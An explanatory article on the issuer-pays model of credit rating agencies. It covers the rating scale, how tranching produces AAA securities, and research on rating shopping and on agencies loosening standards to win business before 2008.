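# Reforming the Issuer-Pays Model of Credit Rating Agencies after 2008

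## What credit ratings are and who pays for them

A credit rating is a graded opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Firms called credit rating agencies publish these opinions on the bonds of companies and governments, and on securities that banks assemble from mortgages and other loans. Three agencies, Moody's, S&P (formerly Standard & Poor's) and Fitch, dominate the business. Since the 1970s they have mainly used the issuer-pays model, in which the borrower, or the bank arranging the sale of the debt, chooses the agency and pays for the rating, and investors read it for free.

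The conflict of interest in this arrangement was visible from the start, but it became a major political issue only after 2007, when mortgage securities with the highest grades collapsed in large numbers. Many critics blamed issuer payment for overly generous grades. The United States and the European Union both rewrote their rules for rating agencies, but neither abolished issuer payment.

### The scale and the line across it

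John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909, in a manual on American railroad bonds. Many lenders, especially small institutions and individuals, could not investigate every borrower themselves and were willing to pay someone who had. According to White's *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (2013), the letter scale now in general use apparently came from Fitch, which entered the business in 1924.

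S&P's scale runs from AAA, which S&P Global Ratings (2025) reserves for borrowers whose capacity to pay is "extremely strong", to D, for default. Grades from AA down to CCC can carry a plus or minus. Each step, such as the one from A to A-minus, is called a notch. Moody's uses its own letters and adds the numbers 1, 2 and 3 instead of signs. The brokerage Charles Schwab matches the two scales roughly as follows.

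| S&P | Moody's | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | Aaa | Highest quality, minimal risk |
| AA | Aa | High quality, very low risk |
| A | A | Upper-medium grade, low risk |
| BBB | Baa | Moderate risk, the lowest investment grade |
| BB, B | Ba, B | Speculative, higher risk |
| CCC, CC, C | Caa, Ca | Highly speculative, very high risk |
| D | C | Default |

The most important notch is between BBB-minus and BB-plus. Debt rated BBB-minus or above is investment grade, and anything lower is speculative grade or, in 1980s slang, junk. The distinction has had legal force since 1936, when US bank regulators barred banks from buying speculative bonds, as identified by "recognized rating manuals". A borrower downgraded from BBB-minus to BB-plus could therefore lose banks as buyers.

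No grade comes with a probability attached. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) describes a rating as an opinion on the relative level of credit risk, so AA debt should default less often than BBB debt, but neither grade commits the agency to a particular default rate. Nor do the agencies all grade quite the same thing. S&P's ratings, in White's account, concern the probability that the lender suffers some loss, while those of Moody's and Fitch also take in how large the loss would be. Take two bonds that each have a 2% chance of default, where the holder of the first would lose everything and the holder of the second a tenth. On the first approach they deserve the same grade, and on the second they don't. (The difference is blurrier in practice, since S&P's own definitions let its analysts allow for recoveries when they rate a particular bond.)

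### The large three and the official list

In the United States, regulators can use an agency's ratings in their rules if the agency is a nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO). The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created the category in 1975. It wanted securities firms to hold more capital against riskier bonds and planned to use ratings to measure the risk, so it had to decide whose ratings would count. It immediately recognized Moody's, S&P and Fitch, and the regulators of banks, insurers and pension funds soon adopted the same list.

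Getting onto the list was hard because the SEC published no criteria or application procedure. It admitted only four more firms in the next 25 years, and mergers eliminated all four, leaving only the original three by the end of 2000. The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 established a formal process, but it forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. SEC staff examine whether an agency follows its own procedures and manages its conflicts of interest, but they do not assess the quality of its ratings, and the SEC (2025) states in a staff report on the agencies that registration is not a "seal of approval".

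Ten agencies were registered with the SEC as nationally recognized statistical rating organizations (NRSROs) at the end of 2024. The SEC's *NRSRO Orders and Notices* lists one more registration, dated January 5, 2026, and its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request* (2026) gives a total of 11 in June 2026.

Adding agencies to the list has done little to reduce concentration in the business. SEC staff found that the large three accounted for 98.8% of outstanding NRSRO ratings in 2007 and 94.15% at the end of 2023, and took 91.9% of the revenue in 2023. Their overall share of ratings is high partly because about 77% of all ratings are on government securities, where they have almost the whole market and one city or state may have many series of bonds. In asset-backed securities, which include mortgage securities, their share was 67%, and issuers have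 more agencies to choose from.

### How the bill passed from investors to issuers

Moody and the firms that followed him sold their manuals to investors, an arrangement called the investor-pays or subscriber-pays model. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the agencies began charging issuers instead. White notes that nobody has thoroughly explored why. The US Congressional Research Service's 2010 report *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* lists four explanations.

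There are four possible reasons why rating agencies switched from charging subscribers to charging issuers. The first is the photocopier, which let subscribers copy a manual cheaply and pass it round, so an agency could no longer count on charging each reader. The second is regulation, because issuers needed ratings to sell to banks and insurers and so would pay for them. The third is the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970, which shook the bond market and may have made other borrowers more willing to pay for confirmation that they were financially sound. The fourth is the growth of securities backed by pools of loans.

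S&P decided to charge municipal issuers in 1968, two years before Penn Central failed, so the bankruptcy cannot have started the change, though it may well have sped it up among corporate issuers. Loan-backed securities look like an even weaker explanation, because modern mortgage-backed securities appeared only in 1970, and until the late 1990s nearly all of them came from government or government-sponsored bodies that guaranteed payment themselves. The bank rule was already more than thirty years old, so it does much more to explain why issuers would agree to pay than why the agencies started charging them when they did. The spread of photocopiers fits the timing, and White cites news reports from the period in which agencies felt unable to raise enough from subscribers, but that evidence is circumstantial. Copying was probably reducing subscription income at a time when regulation had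 already made it possible to charge issuers.

The New York Times asked the obvious question in 1968. Brenton Harries, a vice president of S&P, replied that fees from issuers would not create a conflict of interest. The worry was that an issuer could threaten to take its business to another agency unless it got the grade it wanted. Against this the new model had real advantages. Ratings became free to everyone, and agencies gained access to private information and regular interviews with the borrower, whereas the small agencies that still charge investors tend to work from public data and statistical models. By 2009 agencies working mainly under issuer-pays had issued about 99% of outstanding NRSRO ratings. (The agencies did not all switch at the same moment, which later allowed economists to measure what the change did to the grades.)

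For about three decades, the worry about issuer pressure looked overblown. The agencies had a reputation for toughness in the 1980s and 1990s. White finds no noticeable lapses under such pressure in the ratings of corporate, municipal or government bonds, either then or later, although a bias of half a notch would be hard to see from outside. If the same payment arrangement coexisted with tolerable ratings in one market and disastrous ones in another, payment can't be the whole explanation. The disastrous ratings were of structured securities, which differ from ordinary bonds in ways that left more room for both error and pressure.

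### Making a top-rated security out of ordinary loans

To make a structured security, an arranger (usually a bank) puts hundreds or thousands of loans into a pool and sells claims on the borrowers' payments. It divides the claims into ranked tranches. Payments go to the most senior tranche first, and losses fall on the most junior first. The senior tranche can therefore be much safer than the loans underneath it, though how much safer depends on whether the loans tend to default together.

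Suppose two loans are pooled and split into a junior and a senior claim. Each loan has a 10% chance of default, and a defaulted loan pays nothing. The junior claim fails if either loan defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the junior claim with probability 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Tranching has moved risk from the senior claim to the junior one without making the loans any safer. If the two loans always default together, both claims fail in the same 10% of cases, and the senior claim is as risky as a single loan.

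Between these extremes, if ρ is the correlation between the two defaults, the senior claim fails with probability 0.01 + 0.09ρ. A correlation of 0.1 gives 1.9%, and 0.3 gives 3.7%. So an analyst who estimates each loan's default risk correctly, but treats the loans as independent when the correlation is 0.1, will understate the risk of the senior claim by almost half.

Real tranches are slices of a dollar amount. Take a $100 million pool of mortgages with a $20 million junior tranche and an $80 million senior tranche. In a mild downturn, borrowers owing $20 million default, and the sale of their houses recovers 60 cents on the dollar. In a severe downturn, borrowers owing $50 million default, and the sales recover only 40 cents on the dollar.

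| | Mild downturn | Severe downturn |
|---|---|---|
| Loans in default | $20 million | $50 million |
| Recovered from house sales | $12 million | $20 million |
| Loss to the pool | $8 million | $30 million |
| Loss to the junior tranche | $8 million (40%) | $20 million (100%) |
| Loss to the senior tranche | none | $10 million (12.5%) |

Falling house prices affect the first two rows at once. While prices rise, a borrower who loses a job can sell the house and repay the loan. When prices fall across the country, everybody loses that option, and each foreclosed house sells for less. White describes a widespread belief in the early 2000s that house prices could only go up, and anyone who held it would have had little reason to plan for the right-hand column.

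The agency's judgment about likely losses determines how thick the junior tranche must be. If the agency accepts that losses will almost never exceed $20 million, the arranger can sell $80 million of the pool as AAA. If a more lenient model puts the limit at $10 million, the arranger can sell $90 million as AAA, which makes the whole deal cheaper to fund because investors accept lower interest on AAA debt. Unlike a manufacturing company, which cannot quickly rebuild itself to earn a better rating, an arranger can redraw the tranches until they just meet the agency's test, so a small loosening of the test leads directly to more AAA debt.

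Arrangers also repeated the process by pooling tranches from many mortgage securities and dividing the new pool into tranches. The resulting securities were called collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. Suppose a CDO holds the junior tranches of fifty pools like the one above. It would do reasonably well if the pools suffered mild, unrelated downturns, but a severe national downturn would wipe out all fifty junior tranches and, with them, the CDO's own senior tranche, no matter how large the tranches beneath it were.

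### The downgrades and the value of the fees

Rating agencies began downgrading mortgage securities in bulk in the summer of 2007. By June 30, 2009, S&P had downgraded 63% of the ordinary mortgage-backed securities that it had rated AAA when they were issued between 2005 and 2007, and 52% had fallen below investment grade, according to International Monetary Fund figures reported by White. For AAA-rated CDOs from the same years, the figures were 90% and 80%. One would expect higher figures for CDOs because of their second round of pooling. A downgrade is a revised opinion and does not mean that the holder has lost money. But a AAA rating is supposed to mean that the holder doesn't need to worry, and most of these securities lost that rating within four years.

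The agencies had meanwhile come to depend on this market. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* reports that annual issuance of mortgage securities without government backing grew from $126 billion in 2000 to $1.145 trillion in 2006. Structured securities brought in about 28% of Moody's revenue in 1998 and about 43% in 2006. The 2006 amount, $881 million, exceeded the company's total revenue in 2001, according to the same report.

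An agency that lost the arrangers' business would therefore have lost much of its growth. The usual counterargument is that agencies need to protect their reputations, because investors stop trusting an agency once they catch it trading high ratings for business, and issuers then have no reason to hire it. This restrains an agency as long as it expects to earn more over the years from being trusted than it can earn now by inflating ratings. White accepts the argument for ordinary bonds but thinks that in mortgage securities the short-run gains outweighed the value of a good reputation. The revenue figures show how large the temptation was, but showing that any agency yielded to it requires a way to tell an inflated rating from an unlucky one.

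### Measuring accuracy

The simplest measure is the default rate by grade, which is the share of borrowers holding a given grade at the start of a period that had defaulted by the end. Higher grades should have lower rates. Among companies that S&P rated speculative grade, the global default rate was 1.9% in 2022 and 3.7% in 2023.

A missed default is a default by a borrower with a high rating. Among the U.S. companies it rated at the start of 2023, S&P Global Ratings had two, Silicon Valley Bank and its parent company, both then in the BBB category. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) reports one missed default worldwide in 2024, out of 145 corporate defaults. Of that year's defaulters that had a rating at the start of the year, 91.7% were rated CCC-plus or lower before they defaulted. The number of missed defaults depends heavily on the date from which ratings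 are taken. The major agencies kept the energy company Enron at investment grade until five days before its bankruptcy in late 2001, so a study that used ratings from the day before the filing would not count Enron as a missed default.

A false warning is the reverse of a missed default, a low rating on a debt that does not default in the period measured. The name is a little unfair, because it applies even when the agency judged the risk perfectly. If 3.7% of speculative-grade companies defaulted in 2023, the other 96.3% all count as false warnings for that year. The measure is useful mainly as a check on missed defaults, which an agency can always reduce by rating everybody lower, so a fair comparison has to count both.

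Bond prices offer another kind of evidence about whether ratings give investors new information. If a bond's price drops sharply when an agency downgrades it, investors have probably learned something from the downgrade, but if the price had already fallen weeks before, the agency was late. However, some holders must sell a bond that falls below investment grade, so its price may drop even when the downgrade contains no news.

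Agencies also publish a Gini ratio, which measures how well their ratings rank borrowers by risk of default. It would be 100% if every defaulter had ranked below every survivor, and around zero if the ratings were random. S&P's one-year global ratio rose by 7.6 percentage points in 2023, to 90.7%, which means that defaults were more concentrated among the lowest-rated companies. The number of defaults nearly doubled that year, from 85 to 153, which S&P Global Ratings attributed to inflation and higher interest rates. The ratio is of limited use in the argument over issuer payment, however, because an agency could raise every rating by a notch and leave the order of borrowers, and therefore the ratio, almost unchanged.

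Inflation of that sort affects default rates, but so do many other things. An agency could grade a thousand mortgage securities, each with a true 1% chance of default, and get every grade right. If all thousand depend on the same house prices, there may be no defaults in 99 years out of a hundred and a thousand in the remaining year. That year's record would look like fraud or gross incompetence. An honest agency with a bad model or a corrupt agency could produce the same record.

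Bad luck would not explain ratings that were higher where an agency had more fees at stake. Rating inflation means grades higher than the credit risk warrants under the agency's own stated standards. To detect it, researchers compare the ratings that agencies with different amounts of business at stake gave to similar debts at the same time, or compare an agency's published model with the grade it actually gave. White believes that widespread faith in house prices would have made the mortgage ratings optimistic whoever had paid, and that pressure from issuers made them more so.

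## How choosing among agencies raises the published rating

An issuer can get a higher published rating by collecting preliminary opinions from several agencies, hiring the ones with the most favorable views and leaving the other opinions unpublished. Economists call this rating shopping. It can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest and none changes its opinion, because investors see only the opinions that the issuer selected.

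### From preliminary opinion to published rating

Researchers have described the procedure in most detail for commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS), which are backed by loans on business property. According to *Rating Shopping in the CMBS Market* (Cohen 2011), the bank arranging a deal sent information about the loans to all three large agencies before it hired any of them. Each agency told the bank how much credit support it would require, meaning the share of the pool that would have to rank below the AAA tranche. The bank then hired two agencies, or occasionally all three. Industry sources told Cohen of an unspoken expectation that a hired agency would not ask for much more support than it had first indicated.

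Suppose the three agencies require 13%, 14% and 16% of a $1 billion pool to rank below the AAA tranche. The tranche has to satisfy the strictest agency the bank hires. If the bank hires the first two, it can sell $860 million as AAA, and buyers see two AAA ratings and nothing from the third agency. Any pair that includes the third agency limits the bank to $840 million.

Chu (2013) explains in *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation as a Game of Incomplete Information* that the agencies charged little or nothing for the preliminary opinion and earned their money from publication. In 2006 and 2007, the average fee for a CMBS deal ranged from about $1.25 million at one agency to almost $2 million at another. An agency that the bank turned down lost nearly all of that fee, and it did not normally tell investors its opinion of the deal. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015) note in *Opacity, Credit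 Rating Shopping and Bias* that agencies rarely publish a detailed report on a deal they did not rate. Practitioners told Chu that agencies never learned what their competitors had asked for, so a rejected agency could not be sure that it was the strictest.

Banks sometimes passed over the most lenient pair of agencies. Investors trusted some agencies more than others, and a bank that planned to put its junior tranches into a CDO had reason to hire the agencies that would later rate the CDO. Moody's and S&P remained the most common pair. But an agency could lose business by being strict. Sangiorgi and Spatt cite a press report that Moody's share of commercial mortgage deals fell from 75% to 25% after it raised its standards.

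### The best of several honest opinions

The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose each agency's rating equals the correct rating plus an error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one notch. An issuer that picks one agency at random and publishes that agency's rating, whatever it is, gets the correct rating on average.

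If the issuer asks two agencies and publishes the higher rating, the published rating equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. That average still has an expected error of zero, but the gap between two such errors averages 2/√π, or 1.13 notches, so the published rating is about 0.56 notch too high on average. With three agencies, the errors ranked from highest to lowest average +0.85, 0 and −0.85 notches.

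| What the issuer publishes | Average error, in notches |
|---|---|
| One agency picked at random | 0 |
| The best of two | +0.56 |
| The best of three | +0.85 |
| The best two of three | +0.42 |

This gain arises only when the agencies disagree. If their errors have a pairwise correlation of r, every figure in the table is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 halves the figures. Shared optimism about house prices would therefore have raised every agency's ratings but left issuers less to gain from choosing among agencies.

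The custom of hiring two agencies also matters more than the last row suggests. If the bank hires the two most lenient of three agencies, and the AAA tranche must satisfy the stricter of those two, the tranche's size depends on the middle opinion of the three, which has an average error of zero. Had the bank picked two agencies at random, the stricter one would have been 0.56 notch too cautious on average. Under these assumptions, honest shopping therefore removes the safety margin that a second rating provides, but it does not make the AAA tranche too large on average, however much the agencies disagree. An oversized tranche requires something more, such as a single published rating or standards that were too low to begin with.

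### Why complex securities make shopping more profitable

Skreta and Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) proposes that the growing complexity of securities gave issuers an incentive to shop for ratings that they had largely lacked before the 2000s. In the model, every agency makes an unbiased forecast. The forecasts for a simple asset are nearly the same, so the issuer gains little by hiding one, but they vary more for a complex asset, so the issuer gains more by hiding the low ones.

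The gain in the table grows in proportion to that spread. If the standard deviation is a quarter of a notch, publishing only the better of two opinions adds 0.14 notch, which hardly justifies withholding the other, especially as a second published rating reassures buyers. If the standard deviation is two notches, the gain is 1.13 notches. A bias can thus appear in the published ratings of a new kind of security even though the agencies are as honest as before.

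This fits the contrast between tolerable corporate ratings and disastrous mortgage ratings. But complexity also makes it easier for an agency to build a bad model or to manipulate a good one unnoticed, so the timing alone does not favor ratings shopping over the other explanations.

The model implies that more competition among agencies can raise published ratings without improving them, because an issuer with more agencies to ask has more opinions to choose from. Evidence from the years after the crisis, when new agencies entered the market for structured securities, gives this some support. Flynn and Ghent, in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, find that the entrants gave higher ratings than the established agencies, and that the established agencies' ratings were also higher where issuers shopped more for ratings.

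### When investors can correct for shopping

In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, investors take published ratings at face value. More skeptical investors could mark the ratings down, but they can do so accurately only if they know how many agencies the issuer asked. Sangiorgi and Spatt study this problem in a model with fully rational investors and two honest agencies. An issuer can buy an opinion from one agency or both. It then decides which opinions to publish and whether to build a project and sell it to investors.

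In their example, scaled up here, a project costs $100 to build. It pays $200 if it is good and nothing if it is bad, and 40% of projects are good. Each agency rates projects high or low and is right 90% of the time.

| What the issuer has learned | Chance that the project is good | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One high rating, no second opinion | 86% | $171 |
| Two high ratings | 98% | $196 |
| One high rating and one low | 40% | $80 |

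An issuer with one high and one low rating should abandon the project, because it would spend $100 on something worth $80. But if the issuer can hide the low rating and sell for $171, it will build the project anyway.

Suppose investors can see which agencies the issuer approached but not what the agencies concluded. If an issuer approached two agencies and published only one rating, the other must be low, because the issuer would have published a high one. Investors therefore pay $80, and the issuer gains nothing by hiding the rating. Shopping disappears without any rule that forces the issuer to publish the agencies' opinions.

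If issuers contact agencies secretly, investors can't tell whether an issuer with a single high rating stopped after one opinion or bought a second and hid it. In one outcome that Sangiorgi and Spatt calculate, 68 of every 100 issuers with a high first rating seek a second opinion, and the other 32 stop. Of the 68, about 53 get a second high rating and publish both, and about 15 get a low one and hide it. Investors therefore see about 47 projects with a single high rating. They know that about 15 of these have a hidden low rating, but not which ones, and they pay about $143 for each of the 47.

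At that price investors break even, but they correct for shopping only on average, overpaying for the 15 and underpaying for the 32. Fifteen projects go ahead that nobody would have financed with full information, and an issuer who really did stop after one opinion gets $143 for something worth $171. Issuers as a group would be better off if they could prove that they had not shopped. Agencies have less reason to want disclosure, because issuers will pay more for an opinion they can withhold.

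Even if investors correctly discount an inflated rating, rules based on published ratings don't adjust for the inflation. If a bank's capital charge is lower for AAA debt, the bank gets the lower charge whether or not investors believe the rating.

Sangiorgi and Spatt conclude that issuers should have to disclose the preliminary ratings they receive. The SEC proposed such a requirement in fall 2009 but did not adopt it, and the disclosure rules that took effect in June 2015 apply only once an issuer has decided to buy and publish a rating. The New York attorney general had already reached a settlement in 2008 that required the three large agencies to charge for preliminary work. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, such upfront fees reduce ratings shopping because each extra opinion costs money, but do not eliminate it.

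### What happened in the CMBS market

Unpublished opinions are hard to observe, so researchers look for shopping indirectly. Cohen studied about $645 billion of fixed-rate CMBS issued from 2001 to 2007. Fitch usually had the smallest share of the three agencies, and when it was winning more work, a bank could more credibly threaten to drop Moody's or S&P. The number of other deals Fitch rated in the previous three months does not affect the risk of a particular pool of loans. If otherwise similar pools had less credit support when Fitch was winning more work, something besides credit risk was affecting the ratings.

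To compare similar pools, Cohen controlled for loan size relative to property value, borrowers' income relative to their payments, and how diversified each pool was. Cohen also used more than 750 agency reports to investors to recover the agencies' own, more pessimistic versions of the lenders' figures.

In 2004 and 2005, a rise of about ten percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a fall of about 0.3 points in AAA credit support, equivalent to $3 million of extra AAA debt on a $1 billion deal. In 2006 and 2007, the fall was about 0.24 points. Deals that Fitch rated with either Moody's or S&P had about half a point less support than deals that Moody's and S&P rated together, as one would expect if banks turned to Fitch mainly when it required less. These effects are modest, since typical support was around 12% of the pool.

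Cohen also found a much larger change in how much credit support agencies required for riskier loans. In 2001–03, each additional percentage point in a pool's loan-to-value ratio was associated with about 0.45 points more credit support, but by 2006–07 the figure was less than 0.1. Over the same years, the agencies' own estimates of the average ratio rose above 100%, while lenders kept reporting about 70%. The agencies evidently thought the loans were getting worse, yet they required less additional protection for a given increase in the ratio. They may have believed that CMBS had proved safer than they first feared. Whatever the reason, a change in how agencies translated risk into ratings is different from a bank choosing among fixed opinions.

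Fitch's share might matter because banks could choose more freely among honest opinions or because competitors lowered their standards to keep the work, and Cohen's method cannot separate these explanations. Fitch's share also depends partly on the banks' earlier choices. Cohen and Manuszak (2013), in *Ratings Competition in the CMBS Market*, added an estimate of how likely Fitch was to win each deal. They again found lower support where Fitch was a stronger competitor, although the effect faded once Fitch's share was high.

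Chu modeled the hiring of agencies as an auction in which each agency's bid is the credit support it requires. Chu inferred what each agency really believed from its bid and its published assessment of the loans. By this estimate, the hired agencies' beliefs would on average have justified a rating of about Baa3, the lowest investment grade, for the tranches they rated AAA. The gap is far too large to be explained by selection among honest opinions, though the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how agencies weigh honesty against the chance of being hired. Chu and Rysman (2019), in *Competition and Strategic Incentives in the Market for Credit Ratings*, also find an important distortion, which shrank after the crisis.

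### Whether buyers noticed

Buyers of corporate bonds seem to have taken ratings shopping into account. Kronlund's *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (2019) estimates how favorably each agency tends to rate a given company compared with the other agencies, and finds that new bonds are more likely to carry ratings from the agencies that favor the issuer. The pattern is strongest for bonds with only one rating. Some issuers also delayed a less favorable rating until after the sale. Bonds with ratings biased upward defaulted more often, but investors had demanded higher yields on them from the start.

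The evidence on mortgage securities is more mixed. In *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?*, He, Qian and Strahan (2016) compared tranches issued from 2000 to 2006 that had one rating with those that had several. Below AAA, the tranches with one rating suffered higher losses. Yields at the time of sale predicted later losses on these tranches but not on those with several ratings, while ratings explained less for the tranches with one rating. Buyers seem to have suspected that a pessimistic opinion was missing and relied more on their own analysis.

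The missing opinions are inferred and may not exist, since an issuer might stop at one rating for other reasons, such as cost. A 2013 study of CDOs by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, which Sangiorgi and Spatt cite, also found contrary evidence. CDOs with more ratings sold at lower yields even though they were more likely to default, so buyers apparently trusted the additional ratings more than they should have.

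AAA mortgage tranches, which made up most of the money in a typical deal, do not fit the single-rating pattern. He, Qian and Strahan report that 93% of them had two or three AAA ratings, and that the ratings agreed 97% of the time. They interpret this as a sign that agencies adjusted their views to supply the matching ratings that buyers required. But the way arrangers sized these tranches could explain at least some of the agreement. If arrangers enlarged the AAA tranche only as far as the strictest hired agency allowed, as they did in CMBS, the hired agencies would agree on AAA almost automatically. Their agreement would also not show whether the arranger had asked another agency and turned it down.

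## How agencies loosen ratings to win business

An agency caters when it loosens its judgment to win or keep an issuer's business. Unlike rating shopping, catering changes the opinion itself. The two tend to occur together, because an agency has little reason to loosen its judgment unless the issuer can refuse to pay for an unwelcome rating.

### A fee today against profits later

Agencies have long answered the charge that they cater to issuers by saying their reputations are worth more than any single fee. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) examines that claim with a model in which half of all investments are good and never default, and the other half are bad and default with probability p. An agency examines an investment, gets a signal of its quality that is right with probability e, and tells the issuer what rating it would give. The issuer pays only for a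 rating it wants to publish, and it never wants to publish a bad one because that would put buyers off. After a bad signal, therefore, the agency earns its fee, F, only if it gives a good rating anyway.

Investors discover the lie only if the investment defaults. Since good and bad investments are equally common, one with a bad signal really is bad with probability e, and it then defaults with probability p. The chance of exposure is e × p. Investors ignore an exposed agency from then on, so it loses its future profits, R. The agency inflates the rating when the fee exceeds the expected loss:

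F > e × p × R

Suppose the fee is $1 million, the agency has $8 million of future profit at stake, and its signal is right 80% of the time. If one bad investment in eight defaults, the chance of exposure is 10% and the expected loss is $0.8 million, so the agency profits by inflating the rating. If three in eight default, the chance rises to 30% and the expected loss to $2.4 million, so the agency does better to rate honestly. It switches when the chance of exposure reaches 12.5%, where the expected loss equals the fee.

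The model therefore predicts more ratings inflation in booms. While house prices are rising, few bad loans turn into losses, and a generous rating can go undetected for years. Bolton and colleagues divide investors into sophisticated ones, who understand the agency's incentives, and trusting ones, who take ratings at face value. They expect more investors to be trusting in a boom, when there is less reason to check ratings. The agency may then be able to charge a higher fee, because a good rating is worth more to an issuer when there are more trusting investors to sell to.

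Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* adds two factors. Competition for analysts makes careful work more expensive in good times. Agencies' expectations about the future could raise or lower ratings quality, because an agency has more future fees to protect if it thinks the boom will last than if it thinks the boom is about to end.

Agencies also have more reason to loosen ratings for large customers. In a sample that SEC examiners studied, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of subprime mortgage deals, and 11 accounted for 92% of the CDOs built from them. If refusing one rating also meant losing the arranger's next four deals, the agency would have $5 million at stake today, and even a 30% chance of losing $8 million would not deter it from loosening the rating. A manufacturer that sells a bond every few years can't make that threat, which may be partly why corporate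 ratings held up better.

*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models an agency that can rate accurately until investors trust it and then inflate ratings that they will believe. In this model, concern for its reputation restrains the agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than complex securities. Once complex securities become a major source of income, the agency is too lax at least some of the time, and it always inflates ratings when its reputation is good enough. By 2006 Moody's relied heavily enough on structured securities to make the model's prediction of lax ratings at least plausible.

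Cole and Cooley reach a less pessimistic result in *Rating Agencies*. In their model, reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay, and they instead criticize regulators' reliance on ratings. The theoretical results depend heavily on how well investors can punish an agency. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can tell a lie from an honest mistake after a default, which they admit is "somewhat extreme". An agency has less to fear if investors blame most defaults on bad luck, or if all the large agencies fail together, leaving investors with no obviously better alternative.

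### Ratings above the agency's own model

One way to test whether agencies loosened their standards is to compare their ratings with the output of their own models. Griffin and Tang (2009) did this in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, using data from one of the three large agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each CDO, the agency's model estimated how much of the pool might default in a scenario so severe it should almost never happen. If the estimate was 30%, the model supported a AAA rating for the remaining 70%.

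The agency's model was fairly conventional, and Griffin and Tang came close to its results with a simple simulation. But the tranches the agency actually rated AAA were larger than the model supported, by an average of about 12 percentage points of the whole deal, and 84% of the departures from the model were upward. In the fifth of CDOs with the least AAA debt under the model, the model supported an average of 42.6% of the deal, and the agency allowed 69.4%. In the fifth with the most, the agency allowed 85.3% and made almost no adjustment. As a result, very different pools ended up with AAA tranches of fairly similar size.

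Griffin and Tang found that the adjustments were not explained by features the model leaves out, such as an experienced manager, insurance or a backup source of cash. Such features can give a rating committee good reason to depart from the model. But CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered more downgrades by July 2009. If the committees had spotted real strengths, those CDOs should have held up at least as well as the others.

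The agency had also been applying the wrong default standard. Among AAA tranches issued before April 2007, only 1.4% met its own limit on the probability of default for that grade, and more than 90% met only the limit for AA. In April 2007 most new CDOs began to comply exactly. Using the wrong standard increased the size of the average AAA tranche by only 2.7 percentage points. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its default standards, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, and investors would have paid about $86 billion less for the 916 CDOs. Their estimate relies on the agency's model, so any errors in the model also affect the estimate.

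This evidence does not show the agency's motive. To look for one, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, compared the assumptions Moody's and S&P made for 716 CDOs. On the same deal, the two agencies' estimates of default probability differed by 30% on average and their estimates of default correlation by 57%. Under a common model, such differences would change the size of the AAA tranche by about a tenth. Yet when both agencies rated a tranche and one gave it AAA, the other almost always did too.

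S&P and Moody's each approved more AAA debt than their own models supported when the other agency's assumptions allowed more. When Moody's model supported 10% more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P approved about 7% more than its own model supported. When S&P's assumptions about the pool supported a AAA tranche 10% larger than Moody's did, Moody's exceeded its own model by 3.5%. If the agencies had kept to their standards and issuers had merely shopped for ratings, S&P's departures from its model should have been unrelated to Moody's assumptions.

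To match a rival, an agency needs some idea of what the rival thinks. Agencies apparently lacked this information in the CMBS market, but in the CDO market the bank could selectively pass one agency's preliminary view to the other, according to Griffin and colleagues. Banks also had free access to the agencies' software, so they usually knew in advance which agency would be harder to satisfy.

Part of this relation follows almost automatically from the arithmetic, though. If both agencies approve the same AAA tranche, the one with the stricter model must show the larger gap between its model and its rating. According to the figures, the agencies converged on the same rating, but S&P might have done so because it had good information that was not in its model.

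The CDOs' later downgrades make that innocent explanation less likely. Larger upward adjustments by either agency predicted more downgrades. Where S&P had originally judged a pool riskier than Moody's had, S&P later downgraded the CDO by more than Moody's did, and vice versa. Each agency seems to have returned to its first opinion after the deal was sold.

CDOs with more ratings defaulted more often, which is also evidence against pure shopping, since a CDO that could get AAA ratings from two strict agencies should have been safer. In Griffin and colleagues' larger sample of 2,790 CDOs, the odds that a deal would breach the default conditions in its own prospectus were roughly a third as high if only one of the two agencies had rated it. Only about 11% of the deals had a single rating, so they may have been unusual in other ways. A second rating was worth buying because it lowered the yield,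 which added about $1.5 million to the price of the average AAA tranche, about three times the usual fee.

Chu also compared later loan losses with the inferred beliefs behind the estimate that CMBS agencies privately thought their AAA tranches deserved about Baa3. Among deals with similar credit support, the pools the agencies seemed more confident in did lose less, so the estimates probably have some validity. However, they do not fit the theory of booms very well. By Chu's figures, the distortion was about as large in 2000 as in 2005, and it was smaller in 2007 than in any other year studied.

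### Better ratings for bigger customers

If agencies loosen ratings to keep business, the issuers that bring the most business should get the most generous ratings. He, Qian and Strahan (2011), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, compared mortgage securities from large and small issuers between 2000 and 2006, measuring size by market share in the previous year. Large issuers sold a larger part of each deal as AAA, and the gap was widest in 2006.

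That comparison is limited because researchers can't observe everything about the loans in a pool, so He and colleagues also compared the prices that investors paid for tranches with the same rating. In 2004–06, investors demanded an interest premium about 10% higher from large issuers, or roughly 0.15 percentage points of extra yield. There was no significant difference outside the boom years. By April 2009, the prices of large issuers' boom-year tranches had fallen about 10% further than those of small issuers. Investors had been right to be suspicious of large issuers' tranches, but the extra yield was small compared with the later losses.

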